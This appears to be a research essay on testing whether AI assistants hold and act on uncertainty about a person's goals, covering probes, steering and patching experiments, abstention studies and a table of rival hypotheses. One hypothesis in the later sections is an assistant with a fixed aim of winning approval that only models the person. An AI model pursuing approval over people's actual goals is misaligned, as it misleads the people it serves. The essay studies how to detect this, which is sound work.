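Whether an agent uses its belief when acting or only during training matters if circumstances change after training. Suppose a wrong block now loses 5 points instead of 1. If stone is correct with probability p, placing it has an expected immediate reward of p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 5/6. A programmer can put the new penalty into the search's reward formula, and the search will immediately assign lower values to doubtful blocks. The policy and value heads will still reflect the old penalty, so without the search, the assistant will keep placing doubtful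 blocks until someone retrains it.

The policy head may still use information about the goal. It takes as input the same 64 numbers per location as the goal head, and training the goal head pushes those numbers to encode the goal. The assistant also seems to need evidence from earlier in the session. A version that Laidlaw and colleagues trained without recurrent memory contributed −0.6 per cent of the house, compared with 25.2 per cent for the full agent in the same test. But removing the memory would also have damaged the search's predictions during training. Nobody has tested whether the policy head uses the goal information in the shared layers.

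Other designs put the belief directly in the path to action. A helper in *MindZero* (2026) keeps a list of possible goals with their probabilities and scores each action by its probability-weighted value,

Q(a) = Σ pᵢ V(a | gᵢ).

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, built a controller that helps a person steer a cursor or robotic arm. A learned policy receives the whole probability distribution over goals and decides how much to blend the person's movement with an expert's. When the goal was very uncertain, people finished simulated tasks 23 per cent faster than with methods that infer the goal and choose the level of help separately. But giving the policy the distribution doesn't guarantee that it responds to the spread. Training also adjusts the inference module to improve control, so the module's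 output may move away from the correct posterior.

### Tests that would settle the question

The version of AssistanceZero without search is better to test, because any influence of goal information on its actions must pass through the shared layers. Checking the goal head's probabilities against an ideal posterior would be more useful than another probe, which would add little to what the head already provides. A researcher could calculate this posterior for a small, known set of houses and a simulated person with known habits.

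The order of building offers a behavioural test. A researcher could compare pairs of equally accessible locations where the goal head predicts stone, with probability 0.95 at one and 0.55 at the other, to see whether the policy head favours building at the 0.95 location. A preference would be only suggestive, since the higher-probability locations may be in parts of the house that builders usually finish first.

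An activation intervention could exclude that explanation. The researcher would alter the shared activations at the doubtful location until the goal head's reading for stone rose from 0.55 to 0.95, without changing the blocks or the history. If the policy uses this information, it should become more likely to place stone there. Equally large changes that don't affect the reading should have much less effect. Switching the reading from stone to wood would probably produce a larger response, but a policy that used only the best guess would also respond to that switch.

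If the change has no effect in the last shared layer, the researcher should repeat it in the recurrent memory. The network may use information about the goal to choose an action before the last shared layer, so that only the goal head uses the goal information that remains there.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a good precedent for such an experiment. It studied a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers added vectors learned by probes to the agent's memory to make it plan a longer route for itself or for a box. The agent often followed the new route, while vectors from random probes were much less successful. In the simulated-agent experiments by Ehrlich and colleagues, partly replacing a belief produced intermediate predictions. A similar graded response in AssistanceZero would suggest that the policy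 uses the strength of the belief and not just its direction.

Even a clear positive result would have a narrow scope. The task has no action for asking a question and no off switch, so the assistant can show doubt only by waiting or by working elsewhere. Every goal is a house from one collection, so an assistant that aimed only to complete typical houses would often be helpful. A stronger test would let the assistant learn the block type at one location in exchange for a small penalty, let the person halt it, and include blueprints that differ from the usual designs.

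No published work up to late 2026 appears to have run these interventions on AssistanceZero or a similar agent, although Laidlaw and colleagues have released their code and trained models. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* uses an open-source Minecraft assistant with the same set-up to demonstrate learning from people's actions. Theoretical work has concentrated on performance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly can learn to earn at least about 63 per cent of the reward from the best joint strategy. The guarantee covers a broad class of learning algorithms for the assistant, whether or not they maintain a posterior.

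The nearest experiment on a trained network's internal states comes from Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained recurrent agents on reward alone to make soup with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. Linear probes decoded a partner's speeds from an agent's memory more accurately as an episode went on. The probes were most accurate when the agent had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs, and much less accurate when it couldn't influence them. This supports the idea that training on reward favours information that affects decisions.

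However, those agents always knew that the objective was to deliver soup, and had to infer only how capable their partners were. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the agents' memories to see whether job assignments changed. They suggest starting an agent with its memory from an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. In the Minecraft task, a researcher could give AssistanceZero the memory from a session with a different blueprint and see which house it starts to build.

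## Testing whether decoded beliefs control action

Researchers can run interventions like those proposed for AssistanceZero on any network whose activations they can edit. The closest experiments on language models concern uncertainty about facts and positions on a grid, but a test of uncertainty about goals would have the same problems.

### Steering, patching and ablation

Steering adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer:

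r′ = r + αv,

where r stands for the original activations, v for the vector and α for the strength of the change. A common choice for v is the difference between two averages. For the file assistant, a researcher could average the activations over sessions in which the posterior for "archive" is 0.955, then subtract the average over sessions in which it is 0.7. Adding the result should make the assistant more certain, and subtracting it should make it less certain.

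Patching replaces some activations with those from another run. The researcher might record the assistant's activations after one tagged and one untagged file, then insert them into a session where the person tagged both. The replacement can cover a whole layer or only the part that a probe reads. Ehrlich and colleagues used this kind of replacement to change their networks' beliefs about one simulated agent at a time.

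Ablation removes information, for example by setting activations to zero or to their average over many sessions. If the assistant needs its posterior to decide when to ask, it should ask equally often regardless of the tags once the posterior is removed. Ablation is the least precise of the three methods, because a damaged network can make worse decisions for many reasons.

### Changing the spread but not the best guess

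An ideal experiment would widen the encoded posterior without changing its best guess, then check whether the agent's rate of asking or deferring rises as much as the theory predicts. Suppose the file assistant's activations encode the log odds in favour of archiving. After two tags, this value is 5.24, a probability of 0.995. The researcher lowers it in small steps to 0.85, a probability of 0.7. "Archive" remains the likelier goal throughout, so an agent that acts only on its best guess should archive at every step.

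If a question carries a penalty of 1, an agent that weighs the value of an answer should respond differently under different payoffs:

| Payoffs | Predicted behaviour as the log odds fall from 5.24 to 0.85 |
|---|---|
| Equal stakes | Starts asking below 2.20 (probability 0.9) |
| Equal stakes, tripled | Starts asking below 3.37 (probability 0.967) |
| Safe archiving | Archives throughout and never asks |

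The safe-archiving row is especially useful for detecting a vector that simply makes the assistant more inclined to ask. Such a vector would produce questions there too, even though no answer could be worth the penalty.

The researcher also needs to check whether the edit changed the belief. If the assistant predicts the next tag, that prediction should fall from 0.896 to 0.66 as the probability of "archive" falls from 0.995 to 0.7. If the prediction falls and the assistant still doesn't ask, its choice probably doesn't depend on the belief it uses for predicting. If the prediction stays the same, the edit may not have changed the belief.

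With only two goals, any change in certainty also changes the average payoff of each action, so an agent that works with averages might also respond to it. A goal measured on a scale avoids this problem. Suppose the person wants old files deleted after a certain number of days, and an error of d days loses 0.01d². Without asking, the best choice is the mean of the posterior, whatever its spread, and a true answer is worth 0.01 times the variance. If the mean is 30 days, widening the standard deviation from 5 days to 15 raises the value of an answer from 0.25 to 2.25. An agent that plans for learning should begin to ask when the standard deviation passes 10 days, while an averaging agent would set the limit at 30 days throughout.

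### Why a positive result can mislead

A steering vector may encode the action instead of the belief. The file assistant asks in sessions where its posterior is 0.7 and archives in sessions where its posterior is 0.955, so the difference between the average activations in the two groups includes anything the network computes while preparing to ask. Adding that difference could change behaviour even if the posterior had no role. To reduce this risk, the researcher can build the vector from sessions where the assistant cannot ask, then use it in sessions where it can.

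An edit can also produce activations that never occur in normal use. The network might then ask for help only because its processing has gone wrong, which would look like a response to doubt. Adding random vectors of the same length provides a basic control. Comparing the edited activations with those from real sessions also helps, but even a patch made of real activations can create an unnatural combination when the rest of the network still reflects different evidence.

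Later layers may respond to a direction along which activations hardly vary in ordinary sessions. Pushing activations along that direction would then control the agent's behaviour without showing how the agent normally decides. Small edits that keep activations within their natural range and have correspondingly small effects are therefore better evidence than one large edit that reverses a choice.

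### Why a null result can mislead

When an edit has no effect, the researcher may have changed the wrong part of the activations. A probe can decode the posterior from any quantity that varies with it. The probe might read a tally that the network uses to predict tags, while the choice of action depends on something else in the same layer.

A network may also hold several copies of the same belief. Suppose the file assistant stores three copies of the log odds and acts on their average. After one tag, each copy is 3.04. If the researcher lowers one of them to 0.85, the average falls only to 2.31. Asking becomes worthwhile only below 2.20, so the assistant still archives, even though all three copies affect its choice. Transformers can also be redundant in another way, because later layers can recompute the belief from the tags.

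Some language models recover from an edit while they are writing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while the steering continued. This happened in 3.8 per cent of its responses and in fewer than 1 per cent of the other models' responses. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering.

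Part of this recovery comes from the model's own text. McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama an off-topic opening without steering it, and the model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. They also identified 26 internal features associated with self-correction, and setting these to zero reduced restarts under steering by a quarter. Explicit recovery is too rare to account for most null results, though the study did not count silent corrections. An agent that reasons at length before acting also has more opportunity to undo an edit than one that answers immediately.

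### Confidence and the choice to abstain

The most direct evidence that a language model's doubt affects its choices comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They analysed GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, but excluded a Llama model because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions.

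The models answered 1,000 factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The researchers used another 1,000 questions to calibrate the models' confidence, so that answers given with 70 per cent confidence, for example, would be right about 70 per cent of the time. The experiment had four phases:

| Phase | What the model did | What the phase tested |
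|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose one of four answers | Its confidence when it could not abstain |
| 2 | Chose an answer or abstained | Whether confidence from Phase 1 predicted abstention |
| 3 | Repeated Phase 2 on 500 questions while the researchers steered it (Gemma only) | Whether changing the activations changed abstention |
| 4 | Abstained if its confidence was below a stated threshold | Whether it combined its confidence with the instruction |

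The researchers measured confidence in two ways. Calibrated confidence came from the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For verbal confidence, a separate request showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

In Phase 1, GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly. In Phase 2, it abstained on 56.6 per cent of them and answered 69.1 per cent of the rest correctly. The instructions encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its Phase 1 confidence was about 77 per cent, and a 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points.

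A model could produce this pattern by recognising questions that look difficult, so the researchers compared confidence with other predictors. To measure difficulty, they ran GPT-4o on each question 20 times, with the answers in different orders, and calculated the share of runs that got it right. They also measured how closely each question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and used numerical summaries of the questions' wording and subject. In a statistical model that included all these measures, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor.

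The controls make it less likely that a simple rule about wording explains the behaviour, but confidence left much of it unexplained. In GPT-4o, confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means that a predictor adds nothing and values closer to 1 mean a better fit. Adding all the other measures raised this only to 0.139.

#### Steering Gemma

For Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from 50 separate Phase 2 trials in which Gemma had answered correctly. In half of these trials it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and in the other half only slightly. The vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last position before the answer. They scaled it to 3 per cent of the activations' typical size and multiplied it by a strength of 0.5 to 2.

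Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent, both averaged across layers 30 to 40. General damage to the network would not easily explain why opposite vectors had opposite effects.

Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7 per cent under high-confidence steering, compared with 59.2 per cent under low-confidence steering. This is consistent with steering changing how often Gemma answers but not its ability to answer correctly, because a model that answers more often attempts more questions that it is likely to get wrong.

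The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect between possible routes. One route was a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, which accounted for 67.1 per cent of steering's effect, or 71.0 per cent after they controlled for question difficulty. Another was a change of policy, meaning that Gemma became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence in its best answer. This accounted for 26.2 per cent of the effect.

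#### Stating the threshold

In Phase 4, the researchers told each model to answer only if it was more than T per cent confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose and less often when its Phase 1 confidence was high, and the two effects were similar in size. The other models' abstentions also depended on both confidence and the threshold, but Gemma barely responded to the original instructions. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably at the highest threshold.

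The models did not follow the threshold instruction exactly. When GPT-4o was 80 per cent confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46 per cent. Exact compliance would have meant answering at any threshold below 80. GPT-4o also gave its confidence too much weight, since a one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.80-point rise in the threshold. The figure was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

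Varying the threshold resembles varying the stakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. But the instructions gave the models the threshold directly, whereas an agent deciding whether to ask a person about their goal would usually have to derive it from the payoffs.

Verbal confidence predicted correctness less well than calibrated confidence did, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even with calibrated confidence controlled for. Linear probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted calibrated confidence with an R² of 0.58 and verbal confidence with an R² of 0.39. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the activations represent confidence more richly than either measure captures. If so, a researcher who edits only the direction that predicts one measure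 may miss part of what controls whether the model abstains.

### Confidence or an inclination to abstain?

Gemma's steering vector came from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may encode an inclination to abstain instead of doubt about the answer. The margin was

m = (probability of the best real answer) − (probability of abstaining).

In the high-confidence trials, Gemma's average calibrated probability was 0.64 for its answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-confidence trials, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The two groups therefore differed greatly in confidence, but Gemma was also very close to abstaining in the low-confidence trials.

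The mediation analysis doesn't remove this ambiguity. Gemma always gave the response with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when m was below zero, ties aside. The analysis measured shifts in confidence by how much steering changed m. Any edit that made Gemma abstain, for whatever reason, therefore had to lower m.

For example, suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25, which were the averages without steering. Suppose an edit's only direct effect is to raise the probability of "abstain" to 0.40. The other probabilities must shrink to compensate, so the best answer falls to about 0.30. The analysis would record a shift of about −0.22 in confidence, although the edit changed only the inclination to abstain. The policy measure might capture some of this change, but part of it would still be wrongly attributed to confidence.

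Some features of the experiment do support the confidence interpretation. Gemma answered in all 50 trials used for the vector, so the vector did not simply contrast answering with abstaining. Confidence in the answer also differed by 0.35, more than twice the 0.15 difference in the probability of abstaining. In all four models, confidence measured in Phase 1, when they could not abstain, predicted later abstention.

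A vector built from Phase 1 activations would provide a clearer test. Kumaran and colleagues built theirs from Phase 2 activations so that it would come from the same situation in which they applied it. Adding their existing vector in Phase 1 would also be informative. If it encodes confidence, it should concentrate probability on one of the four answers and raise verbal confidence. If it encodes only an inclination to abstain, it should have little effect.

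Phase 3 is therefore strong evidence that the edited activations control whether Gemma answers, but only moderate evidence that they do so by representing doubt. That doubt also concerns facts rather than the model's objective. A model could abstain because it doesn't know who won an award, while being entirely certain that its task is to name the winner.

Much of the design would carry over to goals. A researcher could collect activations from sessions where the assistant can't ask questions, some with clear wishes from the person and some with unclear ones. The researcher could then build a vector from the difference between the two sets and add it in new sessions where the assistant can ask. Varying the payoffs as in the ideal experiment would show whether the vector changes the assistant's doubt or only its tendency to ask questions.

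### The belief-action gap

A network can also hold accurate information but fail to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this failure in gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI language model. The model moved through a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. The data covered 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

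The method combines a decoded belief with estimated values. Probes give a probability b(s) for each possible state s, which consists of the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. A second procedure, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from the agent's moves to estimate how much it values each state. If g is this estimated value and T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the belief-action gap for the chosen action aₜ is

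R = maxₐ Σ b(s) g(T(s, a)) − Σ b(s) g(T(s, aₜ)), summed over the states s.

This is the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best action under the decoded belief. Okcu and colleagues add to it the value of perfect information about the state, I, to get the total expected regret, which is the average shortfall compared with an agent that knew the true state.

Suppose the file assistant faces equal stakes, with a probability of 0.7 for "archive", and deletes the batch when it can't ask. Deleting has an expected payoff of 3, archiving 7, and acting with full knowledge 10. The total regret is 7, of which 4 is the belief-action gap and 3 is the value of information. If the assistant archives instead, the gap is zero but the regret of 3 remains. If it can ask, with a penalty of 1 for doing so, asking has an expected payoff of 9, so archiving has a gap of 2. The gap can therefore measure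 a failure to ask as well as a wrong guess.

Okcu and colleagues compared moves that gpt-oss-20b made without reasoning with those it made after writing out its reasoning:

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

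The gap accounted for 69 per cent of the regret before reasoning and 46 per cent afterwards. The gap also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in cases where every probe was correct, and from 0.316 to 0.199 in states the probes had not seen in training. Reasoning appears to have made the model less certain of its position but better at acting on what it believed.

That reading is doubtful because the model could see the whole grid, including its own position. It had little reason to be uncertain, and even less to become more uncertain by reasoning. Entropy may have risen only because the probes worked less well on activations from the end of the reasoning. Their accuracy at decoding the exact position fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. In a matched comparison of 15 positions, the researchers asked the model directly whether neighbouring cells were blocked. It answered correctly for every direction at every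 position, while probes on its original activations made mistakes. The higher value of information after reasoning depends on the same decoded beliefs, so it may have the same cause.

The measured gap may also have fallen because the estimates of the model's values improved, even if the model's use of its beliefs stayed the same. An agent's actions tend to look inconsistent with its values when those values are poorly estimated. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's values separately before and after reasoning. On new states, the estimates predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves before reasoning, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing evenly among four directions, and 45.2 per cent afterwards. They caution against comparing the two percentages directly, because the moves made without reasoning were much less evenly spread across the four directions.

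Other findings more firmly support the idea that the model had information it did not use. In three cases it chose to walk into a wall while correctly answering, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. The researchers also interrupted the model repeatedly as it reasoned and made it choose a move, to track how its preference changed. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of its six reported beliefs about the grid was correct. The separate queries may have brought out information that played no part in the model's choices, but that would still be a gap between what it could report and what it used.

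### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues next intervened on the reasoning by pairing the description of one situation with reasoning from another in which the model had chosen a different move. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the described situation.

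Inserting a single sentence was often enough to change the model's move. When the sentence named the second most likely move as the correct one, the model switched to it in every case where its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases. Stronger preferences therefore seem harder to overturn with new text, but they also tended to come late in the reasoning, and accounting for this weakened the relationship considerably.

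Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers chose the last 12 or fewer positions in the reasoning, where a probe could tell fairly well how decided the model was. They then tried to move its choice to a particular action:

| Edit | Choices moved to the intended action (%) |
|---|---|
| Steering along a direction associated with the action | 3.6 |
| Steering along a random direction of the same size | 3.6 |
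| Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision | 0 |
| Replacing all the activations at these positions | 20.8 |

Without the random direction for comparison, 3.6 per cent might look like a weak but real effect of steering. Replacing all the activations produced the intended move more often than general disruption would. It changed the action in 25.0 per cent of cases, and if those changes had been spread evenly over the other three moves, the intended move would have been chosen in only about 8 per cent of cases.

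Okcu and colleagues warn against concluding that the model does not use these activations. They tested only certain layers, directions and parts of the activations, and had no steering direction known to work on this model to check their method against. They also left the rest of the reasoning in place, so the model could still draw on what it had written earlier. That may be why transplanted text had much more influence than edits to the final few positions.

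The edits also targeted the wrong quantity for testing whether belief controls action. They were meant to change the move itself, at a place where a probe could read how decided the model was. No edit changed the decoded belief about position, key or door to see whether the move changed accordingly. The result leaves open whether that belief controls action, and gives even less evidence about what would happen if a researcher spread that belief over more possibilities.

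### Acting on a decoded map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had earlier tested whether the same model's mistakes made sense given its decoded beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they trained a nonlinear probe to reconstruct a map of each grid from gpt-oss-20b's activations before it reasoned. The maps were blurred but usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions. They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and on the real grid.

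On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

The real grid still predicted the model's behaviour better overall, since about 87 per cent of its moves were optimal there. Some mistaken moves will also be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, particularly in open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good. The researchers found closer agreement when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, and they suggest that the model may plan over a range of plausible states. But if a move counts as correct whenever it is optimal for any of these positions,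 adding more positions can raise the score and never lower it.

The researchers' preliminary patching experiments tested whether such representations affect the model's choices. Their probes drew loosely on a 2023 study of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which showed that the network's representation of the board influenced its predictions. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers patched in activations from versions of the grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the positions that held the grid or at the position just before the move. Patching a single layer at the positions from which the probes had decoded the map did not change the model's moves.

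The successful patches reveal little about the map. Replacing every layer at the positions that hold the grid is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the move may only copy the other run's decision. A more specific test would change the decoded goal position at an intermediate stage, leave the grid text unchanged, and check whether the model heads for the new position. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link between these representations and behaviour as an open challenge.

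### A network with a place for beliefs

Finding the right activations to edit is much easier if the designers decide in advance which part of the network will represent a belief. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian is heading to. One part of the network estimates the pedestrian's preferences, and another estimates which places the pedestrian believes are open. A final part predicts the destination from those two estimates and a summary of the current path. The network was trained with the simulated pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs as labels, so the researchers knew what each estimate was supposed to represent.

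They could then edit an estimate and rerun the final part. Halfway along the path, they replaced the estimated preferences with ones that favoured a single category of place, such as places to get food. The predicted probability of that category rose by 0.344 on average. When they changed the belief estimate so that the pedestrian's actual destination appeared closed and similar places open, the probability of the destination reliably fell. The probability of the similar places rose on average, but not consistently across cases.

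Yet a version of the network without the belief estimate also predicted well, with accuracy within one percentage point of the full network's. The estimate was poor at identifying which places a pedestrian believed were closed, and the summary of the path may have contained some of the same information. An intervention can therefore show that a network responds to changes in a belief estimate even when the estimate contributes little to its ordinary performance.

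Doering and colleagues' network only predicts what others will do, but an assistant could have a similar design, with a posterior over the person's goals feeding into its choice of action. A researcher could then widen the posterior directly and count how many questions the assistant asks. However, if the part that chooses actions also received a summary of the person's behaviour, it could learn during training to rely on the summary and largely ignore the posterior. To prevent this, designers would have to ensure that evidence about the person's goals affects the action only through the posterior.

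## Which evidence together would demonstrate objective uncertainty

Each test leaves at least one rival explanation open. For example, if a researcher edits a decoded belief and the agent's choices change as predicted, the agent could still be an assistant that only wants approval, because such an assistant would respond to the same edit. Different tests exclude different rivals, so a suitable combination of results could exclude them all.

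### Five hypotheses and five tests

Suppose a probe recovers a posterior over goals from the file assistant. At least five kinds of assistant could produce that result:

- an assistant that uses the posterior only to predict people, so that it is a byproduct and has no effect on the assistant's own choices;
- an assistant with a fixed aim, such as winning approval, that uses the posterior to model the person;
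- an assistant that follows a learned asking rule, such as "ask until the person has tagged a file";
- a certainty-equivalent assistant, which acts only on its best guess or on average payoffs;
- an assistant that is genuinely uncertain about its objective.

Five tests bear on which of these it is:

- The probe passes its controls, so the reading does not come from the probe's own learning or from something that merely accompanies doubt.
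- Asking tracks the value of information. With the wording fixed, the assistant asks more as the stakes rise, less as the penalty grows, and never when no answer could change its action.
- An intervention on spread alone changes how often the assistant asks.
- The assistant's choices follow a change in the person's goal when the person's reactions stay the same.
- The assistant's choices follow evidence about the goal that comes from an unfamiliar source.

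In the last test, the researcher gives the assistant a new kind of evidence about goals, which it has so far learned about only from tags and direct answers. The researcher tells it that 90 per cent of people who want old files archived renew their storage plan, compared with 10 per cent of those who want them deleted. A renewal is then as informative as a "keep" tag. With equal stakes and a penalty of 1 for asking, a genuinely uncertain assistant asks when the probability that the person wants the files archived is 0.7, but archives without asking after a renewal, which raises the probability to 0.955. An assistant whose rule depends on tags keeps asking after a renewal because it hasn't seen a tag. The new evidence also affects the choices of a certainty-equivalent assistant, which never asks but switches from archiving to deleting when the person cancels the plan and the probability falls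 to 0.206.

| Hypothesis | Probe passes its controls | Asking tracks the value of information | Spread alone changes asking | Choices follow the goal when reactions are fixed | Choices follow a new source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byproduct of prediction | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed aim plus a model of the person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned asking rule | Either | Either | No | Yes | No |
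| Certainty-equivalent agent | Either | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine objective uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries depend on how the researcher sets up the test. The assistant with a fixed aim follows new evidence only if people still approve of getting what they want. The certainty-equivalent assistant ignores the edit to the spread only if the edit leaves its best guess and its average unchanged, as when the posterior widens around a mean of 30 days. This assistant may keep the whole posterior or only a summary, so the probe could succeed or fail.

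The assistant with the learned asking rule passes the fourth test because training has tied archiving to "keep" tags, so it archives tagged batches whether or not anyone will thank it. It may also pass the second test if its rule happens to cover the payoffs the researcher tries.

### Which tests separate which hypotheses

Two hypotheses are reliably separated by a test if one predicts "yes" and the other "no".

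| Test | Pairs that it separates |
|---|---|
| Probe | None |
| Value of information | Byproduct and fixed aim; byproduct and genuine; fixed aim and certainty-equivalent; certainty-equivalent and genuine |
| Spread alone | The same four pairs; fixed aim and asking rule; asking rule and genuine |
| Goal changed, reactions fixed | Byproduct or fixed aim from asking rule, certainty-equivalent or genuine (six pairs) |
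| New source of evidence | Byproduct or asking rule from fixed aim, certainty-equivalent or genuine (six pairs) |

Two yes-or-no tests have only four possible combinations of results, so telling five hypotheses apart requires at least three tests. One must be the change of goal, because no other test separates a fixed aim from genuine uncertainty. Another must be the new source of evidence, because no other test reliably separates an asking rule from a certainty-equivalent agent. Those two tests can't separate a certainty-equivalent agent from a genuinely uncertain one, so the third must be either the value-of-information test or the intervention on spread.

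Two tests are enough to establish whether the agent is genuinely uncertain. The change of goal rules out a byproduct and a fixed aim, and the intervention on spread rules out an asking rule and a certainty-equivalent agent. Replacing the intervention with the value-of-information test would make the evidence purely behavioural, but an agent with a broad enough asking rule could then pass.

The probe alone doesn't separate any pair, but the intervention depends on it because the researcher has to find the belief before editing it. The edit also has to come early enough to affect the decision. In the grid experiments of Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move had stopped changing by about halfway through its reasoning in the median decision. When the written reasoning included a choice, the preference had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens (word fragments). An edit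 made after the preference settled might have no effect even if the belief had shaped the decision.

### A worked example with invented likelihoods

Real test results are less clear-cut than these yes-or-no predictions, so it helps to treat each result as evidence for or against each hypothesis. The numbers below are invented, and each is the probability that an assistant of a given kind would pass a given test.

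| Hypothesis | Probe | Value of information | Spread alone | Goal changed | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byproduct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed aim | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Asking rule | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Genuine | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose the researcher initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 20 per cent. If the probe succeeds, Bayes' rule gives genuine uncertainty a probability of

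0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.9 / 4.1 ≈ 0.22.

The probe has barely changed the odds, because it would probably have succeeded under every hypothesis. Combinations of tests do much more. If, given the hypothesis, the results are independent, their probabilities can be multiplied:

| Tests passed | Probability of genuine uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20 |
| Probe | 22 |
| Spread alone, goal changed | 72 |
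| Spread alone, goal changed, new source | 79 |
| All five | 87 |

After an agent passes all five tests, the fixed aim accounts for 11 of the remaining 13 percentage points, because only one test counts against it. A sixth test should therefore use another situation in which approval and the person's goal conflict.

If the assistant passed everything except the intervention on spread, the probability of genuine uncertainty would be 54 per cent. It doesn't fall further because the example assumes a one-in-five chance that a genuinely uncertain assistant fails this test, for instance because the researcher edited the wrong copy of the belief.

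#### Tests that succeed or fail together

Multiplying is a mistake when one result makes another more likely under the same hypothesis. The correct rule for two results A and B under a hypothesis H is

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) · P(B | A, H).

Repeating the value-of-information test with ten different sets of payoffs may add little evidence. A rule that adjusts to one new set of payoffs may well adjust to all ten, and an assistant that weighs the value of an answer once will probably do so every time. One pass favours genuine uncertainty over an asking rule by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. If every assistant either passes all ten versions or fails them all, ten passes favour genuine uncertainty by the same ratio. Multiplying the ten ratios would give about 110 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent under each hypothesis.

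Results from different kinds of test can also depend on each other. If one person writes all the scenarios and tends to describe the right action more warmly, an assistant that has learned to notice this could use that cue to pass the tests of asking, changed goals and new evidence. Using different writers, simulated people and network layers would make the results more independent.

### Approximate reasoners

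Someone might object that this standard is too strict, because people, animals and trained networks all reason approximately, and few would start asking at exactly the predicted probability.

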